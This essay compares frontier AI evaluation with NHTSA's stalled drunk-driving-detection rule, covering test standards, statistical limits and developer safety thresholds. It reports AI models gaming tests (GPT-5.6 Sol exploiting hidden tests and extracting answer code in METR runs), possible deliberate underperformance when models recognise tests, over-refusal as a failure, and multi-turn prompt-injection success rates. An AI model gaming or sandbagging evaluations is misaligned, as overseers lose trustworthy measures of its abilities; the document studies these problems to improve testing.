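AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It would struggle to do so anyway, because it gets early access to models under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The episode seems to have ended well, but an institute that depends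 on voluntary access can't easily insist on a limit that developers or the American government dislike.

Britain also belongs to a network of public institutes that test AI, which was founded in 2024. The other members come from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and the European Union is also a member. They have had good reason to compare methods, because if two governments test the same model differently, its developer may not know which result counts. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of standardisation between the British institute and its American counterpart.

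The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and is meant for third-party evaluators. The guidance explains how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, record and debug a run, and refine elicitation over repeated attempts.

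Whether test results are comparable depends on details that a score doesn't show. AISI found that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent can use during a test changes its measured ability, and also how fast frontier models appear to improve. Two institutes with different caps could therefore disagree about a model even if both tested it competently. Guidance that makes them report their settings solves part of the problem, but they would have to use the same settings to remove the disagreement.

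Some members have published separately on questions that the network considers open. Singapore's institute examines how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model. Canada's discusses how much evaluators should publish, since a full account of a biological or cyber test could help an attacker or spoil the test for later models. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which results would change a decision. This advice comes closest to addressing what the pass mark should be, but it leaves each evaluator to work that out with the decision-maker. The network plans to turn next to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

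The older standards bodies have mostly written about AI in general. In November 2020, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology, jointly published a technical report on testing AI-based systems. In 2022 they published a specification for measuring how accurately a program sorts items into categories. They have since started a broader series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes work on red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These documents can give evaluators good practices and a shared vocabulary, but they were not designed to establish whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid.

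Standards for AI security have moved faster. In December 2025 the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, which sets minimum requirements for protecting AI systems against attack. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to a British code of practice that went out for consultation in 2024. The agencies had issued their guidelines in November 2023, about two years before the standard. ETSI could draw on decades of work in ordinary computer security, and nobody has a comparable base for measuring dangerous abilities. Even so, ETSI was still working on the document for assessing conformity with the standard when it came out.

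### Duties without tests

The table lists the efforts by start date and counts the time to December 2026. For state laws, the count starts when a legislator introduced the bill.

| Effort | Start | Latest known step | Time since start | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC work on testing AI | November 2020 | general guidance published, broader series under way | 6 years 1 month | how to test AI systems in general |
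| Call by Anderljung and co-authors | July 2023 | recommendation | 3 years 5 months | that developers should test before release |
| International network | 2024 | first guidance, July 2026 | about 2 years | how to run comparable benchmark tests |
| NIST AI 800-1 | July 2024 | second draft, January 2025 | 2 years 5 months | how to manage misuse risk |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | in force since January 2026 | 1 year 11 months | a duty to publish risk assessments and follow one's own framework |
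| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | signed, in force from January 2027 | 1 year 9 months | a similar duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | audits from 2028 | under 2 years | a duty to undergo audits |
| NIST AI 800-2 | January 2026 | draft, comments closed in March 2026 | 11 months | how to run and report automated benchmarks |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | order issued | 6 months | a cyber test and threshold, both classified |
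| AISI best practice | October 2026 | plan | 2 months | nothing yet |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | November 2026 | draft, comments until February 2027 | under 1 month | how to measure uplift |

The laws in the table require developers to assess their models, publish what they find or submit to an audit. The technical documents explain how to run a good test but are voluntary. No public document in the table does both, and none sets a result at which a developer must stop. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but a voluntary code of practice fills in for harmonised standards that do not yet exist.

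Legal duties have arrived quickly by historical standards. SB 53 took effect two and a half years after the call by Anderljung and his co-authors, whereas the FAA took more than five years just to propose requiring 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. But the FAA's proposal specified how many hours the recorders had to hold. A legislature can require developers to assess catastrophic risk without knowing how to measure it, so such a law is much easier to write than a binding standard.

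It may still make sense to impose the duty before a standard exists. If developers have to publish their methods, standards committees can compare them, and laws that mention audits give companies a reason to want a common test. The danger is that people come to see the duty as sufficient, as the NTSB saw the discretionary pipeline rule of 2003 before the San Bruno explosion.

No binding American test standard for frontier models has been proposed yet, and no federal agency has clear authority to issue one. Anyone drafting a proposal would first have to decide what limit to set. OSHA's standards took 39 months on average from proposal to final rule. At that pace, even a proposal published in January 2027 would become final around April 2030.

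## Rules that waited for a performance criterion

Choosing a limit can delay a rule for years, even after a legislature has ordered the rule. The regulator must specify the required result, the limit, the test conditions and how often a device may be wrong. Without all four, manufacturers cannot tell what to build and inspectors have nothing to check.

For American cars, the criterion is also a legal requirement. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, NHTSA may only set standards that are practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so when they certify a car they must know for certain whether it would pass the agency's test, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice asking the public for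 information, cites two appeals court decisions on the meaning of "practicable". In 1995, the court advised against standards with many known technical problems and no agreement on how to solve them. In 1979, the court doubted that a safety system could be practicable if it annoyed motorists so much that they switched it off. A carmaker can sue over a standard that doesn't meet these legal requirements, and a court can strike it down.

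The NTSB sometimes asks for the performance criterion separately. In 2012 it made one request for speed limiters in heavy vehicles and another for performance standards for them. NHTSA's list of open recommendations also includes a 2018 request for test criteria for automated systems that protect pedestrians and a 2020 request for performance standards for systems that monitor drivers in partly automated cars. At a March 2026 hearing on two crashes involving such cars, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that "in a perfect world" NHTSA would set minimum performance standards for safety technologies, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

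### Technology that stops a drunk driver

In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes in which at least one driver had 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per decilitre of blood, the legal limit in most states. That was about 30 percent of all road deaths. Most states already require some convicted drivers to use an ignition interlock, a device the driver blows into that keeps the car from starting if it detects alcohol, usually above 0.02. NHTSA has published model specifications for these devices, so it knows how to write a criterion for them. But few sober people would accept blowing into a tube before every trip, so a device for everyone would have to be passive, meaning it works without any action by the driver.

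NHTSA and an industry group, the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, began a joint research programme on such devices in 2008. The programme is developing a breath sensor and a touch sensor. The breath sensor draws in cabin air and uses infrared light to measure alcohol and carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide level shows how much the driver's breath has mixed with other air. The touch sensor shines near-infrared light into the skin of the driver's hand, for example through the start button, and calculates blood alcohol from the light that comes back. In December 2021 the programme released its first design, a breath sensor for fleet vehicles, but the driver still had to blow towards it.

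Congress acted before a passive version was ready. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 15 November 2021 gave NHTSA three years to issue a final rule requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in new passenger vehicles. Under section 24220, the technology must "passively and accurately" detect blood alcohol at or above the legal limit, or monitor a driver's performance and accurately identify whether they may be impaired, or both. If it detects either, it must prevent or limit driving. The Act does not specify how accurate the technology must be.

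The NTSB issued recommendation H-22-022 on 20 September 2022, ten months after the law. The agency recommended much the same equipment for all new vehicles and, like the law, did not specify how accurate the equipment had to be.

NHTSA published its advance notice in January 2024 to gather the information it needed to write performance requirements. It received more than 18,000 comments, about 3,000 of them unique. The agency had still not proposed a rule when the deadline passed in November 2024. A month later it sent Congress a first report, also titled *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024). Its researchers had reviewed 331 detection technologies and found none on sale that could measure a driver's alcohol level or identify drunkenness during driving. In its February 2026 report, the agency described the findings as materially unchanged, and neither report gave a date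 for a rule.

Opponents, who call the device a "kill switch", have meanwhile tried to stop it. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to defund the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan That Could Stop You From Driving* (2026). That spring, Representatives Roy (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026) and Burlison (*Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, 2026) each drafted an amendment to repeal section 24220. The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an article critical of the mandate, pointed out that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule as of late October.

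### What the regulator could not specify

Congress did set a threshold of 0.08 for devices that measure blood alcohol, but NHTSA asked in its notice whether that was the right level. In 2020, 2,041 people died in alcohol-related crashes where a driver was below it, and a driver at 0.06 might assume it is safe to drive because the car starts. The agency also asked whether a device that measures alcohol in the breath would legally count as detecting blood alcohol.

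Devices that monitor driving have no threshold to meet. NHTSA found no consistent engineering definition of "impairment", and tired drivers can look much like drunk ones on camera. In driving-simulator research for the agency at the University of Iowa, software occasionally classed drowsy drivers as drunk. The difference matters because a warning that might get a tired driver to take a break won't make a drunk driver sober.

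NHTSA also asked how many sober drivers a device could wrongly stop from driving before the burden became too great, and whether the required accuracy should be fixed from the start or become stricter over time. Two years later, it had still not decided how accurate the technology must be.

The agency also asked how long a driver should have to wait for a reading, and whether the car should repeat the reading during the trip in case the driver drinks at the wheel. The permitted wait affects accuracy, since a sensor can generally give a better reading when it has longer to sample.

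A passive sensor is harder to test than an interlock because nobody blows a measured breath into it. Testers could use volunteers who have been drinking, but people absorb alcohol at different rates depending on body mass, food and other factors, so the test would be hard to repeat. NHTSA was therefore developing a machine that simulates a breath containing a known amount of alcohol. By February 2026 it had a prototype but still had to validate it, and it was only exploring an equivalent for touch sensors. Camera systems would need different tools, and the agency had asked whether testers should drive the car or put sunglasses on the person in front of the camera.

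Even a perfect reading does not determine what the car should do. Keeping a parked car from moving is fairly safe, but stopping a moving car in its lane could cause a crash.

### One error in a thousand

The tolerated error matters because people drive so often. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States, or about 622 million a day, and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or 348,000 a day. On these figures, about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver.

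Suppose every car had a detector that took one reading per trip and was right 99.9 percent of the time, for sober and drunk drivers alike. Each day, the detectors would prevent nearly all of the 348,000 trips by drunk drivers and about 622,000 trips by sober ones, so almost two-thirds of the drivers stopped would be sober.

The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates, still assuming that the detector catches 99.9 percent of drunk drivers.

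| False alarms per sober trip | Sober trips stopped each day | Sober share of all stops | False alarms for someone who makes 1,000 trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 622,000 | 64% | one a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62,000 | 15% | one in 10 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,200 | 2% | one in 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 620 | 0.2% | one in 1,000 years |

A detector with one false alarm per thousand trips would wrongly stop about 227 million trips a year. NHTSA gives a lower figure for 99.9 percent accuracy, "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including drunk drivers the device misses. The agency does not show its calculation, but its range would fit a period when only some cars had the device. If one car in twenty had it, there would be about 11 million false alarms a year. NHTSA knows of no technology whose makers claim anything close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

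The share of stopped drivers who are sober depends on the estimated number of drunk trips, which may be too low. If there were five times as many drunk trips, only about a quarter of stopped drivers would be sober, but the same number of sober drivers would be stranded.

The assumption that every sober trip carries the same risk of a false alarm is less realistic. A sensor that measures alcohol is most likely to err near its limit. It might often read 0.07 as 0.08 but very rarely stop someone who has drunk nothing, and on most trips the driver has drunk nothing. NHTSA is referring to detection around the legal limit when it calls the current error rate "unacceptably high". The true number of false alarms could therefore be far below 622,000 a day, although mouthwash, hand sanitiser or a drink spilled on clothing could still cause a false reading on a breath sensor. A good criterion would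 probably set separate error limits for drivers with no alcohol in their blood and those just under 0.08, but NHTSA has proposed neither limit.

### No devices without a rule, no rule without devices

To set those error limits, NHTSA would need to measure how well detectors perform in ordinary cars. It can't, because no production car has a touch or breath sensor for alcohol. Carmakers have little reason to install one without a rule, since few buyers would pay extra for a device that might leave them stranded. And NHTSA says it cannot propose a rule until it has resolved questions including whether the technology is ready and how to test it.

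Carmakers have often announced such devices. According to NHTSA, General Motors experimented in the 1970s with a ten-second steering test that a driver had to pass before the car would start. In 2007 Toyota reportedly hoped to have cars that detect alcohol in the driver's sweat on sale by the end of 2009. Around the same time, Nissan built a concept car with alcohol sensors in the gear knob and seats. NHTSA's review found neither Toyota's nor Nissan's system on the market.

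Public money and outside pressure can weaken this circular dependence. The programme begun in 2008 plans to license its sensors to any carmaker or supplier on the same terms. Several states have put its breath sensors in their own vehicles to collect data, though drivers still have to blow towards them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars, will count features that address impaired driving towards its top award by 2030, which gives carmakers a reason to install a detector before any rule requires one. Evaluators of frontier models have an easier start in this respect, because they already have models to test.

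### Setting a provisional limit

Supporters of the law think NHTSA should issue a rule before the technology is ready. Once a rule sets a limit and a date, every carmaker needs a detector, so suppliers have a guaranteed market and a reason to invest. NHTSA acknowledged in its notice that the Safety Act does not require a technology to be developed, tested and ready when the agency issues a standard.

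In Streetsblog USA's *The Ultimate Solution to Impaired Driving Is Within Reach* (2023), a member of a technical working group convened by the law's sponsors urged NHTSA to issue the most ambitious rule possible by its deadline. The experts in Streetsblog USA's *Experts Urge Feds to Get Impaired Driving Tech Right* (2024) preferred to phase the technology in, though not too gradually, so that NHTSA would have time to correct misinformation about it. In the *Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act* (2025), Representative Debbie Dingell and Senator Ben Ray Luján called the technology "real, achievable, and long overdue" and cited an Insurance Institute estimate that putting it in all new vehicles could save more than 10,000 lives a year. That benefit would grow slowly as people replaced their cars. The law gives carmakers two to three years to comply, so even a rule issued on time would have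 applied only from late 2026 or 2027.

NHTSA raised the idea of a provisional limit in its notice. Cars would first have to detect drivers at 0.15 or above, and later those at 0.08, once sensors had improved. This approach has a lot to recommend it, because nearly two-thirds of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve someone at 0.15 or above, and a sensor set that high would rarely stop a driver under the legal limit. The required accuracy could also start low and rise on fixed dates.

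A limit of 0.15 might not satisfy the 2021 law, because NHTSA described the later step to 0.08 as the one needed to comply. The agency could probably still set the 0.15 limit under its general Safety Act power to regulate impaired driving. The missing test procedure is a bigger obstacle, because until NHTSA has validated its breathing machine, a carmaker cannot be certain that its car would pass at either limit.

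A regulator can also misjudge how quickly a technology will improve. NHTSA recently gave carmakers two more years to meet its 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", according to *NHTSA*, a trade-press report in Land Line. But braking engineers still have a limit to design for and a deadline, which is September 2031 for the major carmakers, while engineers working on alcohol detectors have neither.

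The case for a provisional limit is stronger for breath sensors than for cameras. Once NHTSA's breathing machine is ready, the agency could propose a limit of 0.15 for breath sensors and learn from the first cars how strict the later limit should be. It can't yet set a provisional limit for cameras because it hasn't settled which signs of drunkenness they should measure.

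## What a performance criterion for an AI evaluation must state

A breath sensor has a definite thing to measure, alcohol in the blood. NHTSA's difficulty is detecting it passively and deciding how many mistakes to allow. Evaluators of frontier models also have to decide what to measure in the first place.

A criterion must specify seven things before evaluators can use it to pass or fail a model. The table specifies them for a hypothetical test of whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping someone make a chemical weapon.

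| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harm | An untrained person makes a chemical weapon with the model's help |
| Measured quantity | How often testers get usable instructions out of the model |
| Tasks | Conversations of up to ten replies, which the developer has never seen |
| Elicitation effort | 40 hours of work by each skilled tester, using any publicly known trick |
| Scoring rule | A conversation fails if any reply contains a usable step, in the opinion of two chemists |
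| Limit | Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 conversations |
| Allowed uncertainty | 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below the limit |

Experts would dispute every row.

### Which harm, and how much of it

Developers' safety frameworks do not all cover the same harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks and found that most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, typically including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control, because it considers research on the likelihood of those harms too immature. Most companies don't explain what they leave out.

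xAI and OpenAI also set different thresholds for harm. For misuse, xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

None of the twelve companies states what probability of such an event it would accept. Specifying the size of a harm is of little use without that probability, since almost any widely used technology has some small chance of contributing to a hundred deaths. Accident records helped aircraft and pipeline regulators judge such chances. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier models, so experts argue from scenarios and disagree about which are believable.

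### Refusal rates and construct validity

Evaluators cannot let a catastrophe happen in order to measure it, so they measure a proxy. Construct validity is the extent to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to represent.

Refusal rates can fail as a measure of safety, even though they are easy to collect and declining a harmful request looks safe. Evaluators send a model harmful requests and count how many it declines. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, but in a paper of 13 November 2026, covered by Business Standard, Anthropic argued that such a model is not necessarily safer. Someone with suicidal thoughts may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Anthropic wrote that simply declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure", according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

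In biology and cybersecurity, the same question can come from a researcher or an attacker, and refusing both blocks legitimate work. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A model could then not pass by refusing everything. A criterion using these measures would need a limit for each rate, and someone would have to decide which requests are harmful.

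That decision is hard even for specialists. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the severity ratings given by about 30 frontier models differed significantly from the experts' ratings, and that in most cases the models answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Whether answering is a failure depends on the question. Scale's research lead gave the example of synthesising a protein, which could lead to a good material or a bad one.

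The models answered about half the dual-use questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67 percent. Scale wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, but accuracy measures that only indirectly. A novice may not be able to use a correct answer, or may find the same answer in a textbook. An uplift study would measure the gain more directly but would be much more expensive.

Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they cannot measure personality directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their checks to AI benchmarks. The first, convergent validity, means that models that do well on one test of an ability tend to do well on other tests of it. The second, discriminant validity, means that the scores separate that ability from other abilities. Evaluators can try these checks for mathematics, which has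 many benchmarks to compare. They have fewer tests of weapons-related abilities and often keep them secret.

The wider field has not settled what it is measuring either. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, giving "harmlessness" as one example. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. These were academic benchmarks published up to 2024, so the private tests that developers and governments run today could be better.

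### Choosing tasks and trying hard enough

Even with agreement on what to measure, evaluators would still have to choose the tasks. Bean and colleagues consider a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks.

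Results from testing a model's safeguards depend a lot on how many messages the tester sends. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with a single prompt and 24.7 percent of the time over several messages. With a 10 percent limit on successful attacks, the model would pass the single-prompt test and fail the multi-message test.

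A criterion must also state the setting in which the model is tested. In pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found kinds of misuse on a graphical computer interface that were absent or much rarer in text chat, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. A criterion that covered only chat would have missed them. But developers keep adding ways to use their models, and a standards committee would have trouble updating the criterion quickly enough.

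A criterion must also state who may see the tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that hides its data from developers. As with the classified cyber benchmark, secrecy protects the scores but stops developers from checking their own models first. A published standard could include sample tasks and the rules for writing the rest, which would give developers a fair idea of how their models would score. Developers could still train a model on similar tasks, and evaluators would then have to work out how much of a good score came from that training.

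Testers face a similar problem in deciding when to stop elicitation. Ideally, they would try as hard as the people they are worried about. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledge in their frameworks that testing should match what realistic attackers could do, and both list some methods, but Stelling and colleagues found no specific quantities in either framework. Five of the twelve companies did not address whether testing should match what attackers could do.

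No amount of effort is obviously enough to establish that a model lacks an ability. A government with a stolen model could spend months training it further and building tools around it, and few testers have that long. The criterion could instead set how much skilled labour and computing power testers use. A pass would then mean that the model had not shown the ability with those resources, which is a narrower claim than saying it lacks the ability. Evaluators would also have to specify the model's settings. In Cisco's tests, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-message attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 percent.

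A larger budget may not help if the model holds back deliberately. Anthropic has warned that its models sometimes recognise tests and could underperform on purpose, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Three scores from the same runs

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

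GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table adds an invented limit, under which a model fails if its horizon is 50 hours or more.

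| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 50-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | pass |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | fail on the estimate, but the interval includes the limit |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given | fail |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the model has the skill that a task was designed to test. Someone who worries about losing control of AI systems might prefer to count it as success, because a model that can break the rules of a test may be able to break other rules. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated avoids that disagreement, but it left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval became too wide to be useful.

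METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more. METR also believes the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a committee would have to settle the scoring rule and the tasks together.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. Experts can sensibly reason this way, but an inspector cannot apply a criterion that includes "consider the long-term trend", and a developer could easily challenge the result.

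Scoring is harder still when the model writes free text. Evaluators increasingly use another AI model to judge these answers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic is concerned that these judges can overlook harmful information and give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. A judge may also rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning.

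A criterion that limits failures to 5 percent must state whether it means 5 percent of replies or 5 percent of conversations. Anthropic would fail a model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point in a simulated conversation, which can produce a much higher failure rate than scoring each reply separately. If a model gives a bad reply 2 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 18 percent of ten-reply conversations, since 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.18.

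### Accuracy on which questions

Bean and colleagues found that 16 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evaluators who report an interval may still not make clear what it describes.

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included.

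If a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time evaluators repeat the test, its benchmark accuracy is 90 percent, with no uncertainty. To estimate its generalized accuracy, evaluators treat the 200 questions as a random sample. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval is roughly 86 to 94 percent. If the questions test dangerous knowledge and the limit is 92 percent, the model is under the limit on this test, but evaluators cannot claim with 95 percent confidence that it is in general.

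Generalized accuracy usually seems the better choice for a safety criterion, because attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions. But calculating it assumes that those questions are a representative sample. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used random sampling, and nobody has a list of everything an attacker might ask.

Evaluators also need to know where the variation comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, gives the example of two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. One set consisted of word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. Adding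 questions would do more to narrow the interval for the table problems, while repeating questions would help more with the logic problems. Testers who collect only one answer per question cannot distinguish these two sources of variation, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) warns that scores based on single answers have a large variance.

Keller and colleagues recommend separating the sources of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In their tests on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. A standard would have to specify which method to use, or a developer could pick whichever one showed that its model met the limit.

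Adding questions to an evaluation cannot correct for a biased judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates error due to the questions from error due to a judge treating one AI system differently from another. Evaluators can reduce the first by adding questions, but they can reduce the second only by adding judges. If a single AI judge scores its own developer's model 2 points too high, it will still do so after 10,000 questions.

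### Three thousand runs without a failure

For rare failures, the allowed uncertainty determines how large the test must be. Suppose evaluators run a model *n* times, and each run has the same independent probability *p* of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the 95 percent upper bound, they look for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

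(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. A hundred runs without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the limit in the invented example, evaluators need about 3,000 runs without a failure. For 1 in a million, they need about three million. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and evaluators need about 4,700 runs to support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

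An evaluator who can afford to run 3,000 short chats may not be able to afford 3,000 attempts at a task that takes an AI agent hours. An uplift study with 3,000 volunteers is hard to imagine.

The test can also reject a model that meets the requirement. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs and so being rejected. Allowing one failure in 4,700 runs reduces the chance of rejection to about 8 percent but makes the test longer. Whoever sets the criterion therefore has to balance the risk of approving an unsafe model against the risk of rejecting a safe one, much as NHTSA has to weigh missing drunk drivers against stranding sober ones.

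All of this assumes that the runs are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Evaluators may write 30 prompts and run each one 100 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. If a model either always fails on a given prompt or never does, the repeats add no information. The evaluators have then tested only 30 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10.

Most cases lie in between. Statisticians measure how similar repeated results are with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the repeats are independent and 1 if they are identical. With *n* runs in total and *m* runs per prompt, the effective number of runs is approximately *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number from 3,000 to about 275, which raises the upper bound from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a statistical model that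 treats runs of the same prompt as related, and a standard could require such a model. The standard would also have to set a minimum number of different prompts, because no analysis can recover information about untested prompts.

Using the same judge to score every run also makes the results depend on each other. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 runs with no recorded failure support a bound of only 1 in 500. Most importantly, attackers search for a prompt that works rather than choosing prompts at random, and they can then reuse and share it. A very low average failure rate may therefore be weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker. For that threat, it would be more useful to measure how much skilled work it takes to find a first reliable method.

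### The limits developers set for themselves

No public standard sets limits, so the limits in use come from developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published an assessment of these frameworks in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a later revision, overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

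The table compares some of the thresholds they examined. Companies have updated several of these documents since.

| Developer | Threshold | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI speeds up research so much that a generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | which improvements count as a generation |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed attack, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company | how to show that no other tool would suffice |
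| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a capability level linked to a "heightened risk of severe harm" | what counts as heightened or severe |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Safeguards make attackers "highly unlikely" to extract seriously harmful help consistently | how unlikely, and how consistently |

OpenAI's threshold for research is the most measurable of these, and it is unusual. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. None scored above 10 percent for numerical limits on safeguards, such as a promise that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to bypass the safeguards would succeed. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version.

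There are three reasons to treat the scores with caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The reviewers checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was a good one, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high. They also borrowed their criteria from industries with decades of practice, so low scores were to be expected. But readers can check the finding about numbers, because the assessment quotes the companies' wording.

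Some limits also depend on competitors. Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's framework both had clauses that let the company judge its safeguards relative to what others do. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little further risk. That may be true for each company individually, but if they all reason this way, the limit can gradually fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

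The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy as a plan of action that relies on flexible argument and binds the company to very little. Anthropic might reasonably reply that fixed commitments are hard to keep when the evidence is unclear. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company reported in September that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer give this assurance for its current models, so it had added stronger safeguards. A vague threshold is good enough while models are far below it, because every reasonable reading gives the same answer. It stops being useful as models get close to it, which is when a developer most needs it.

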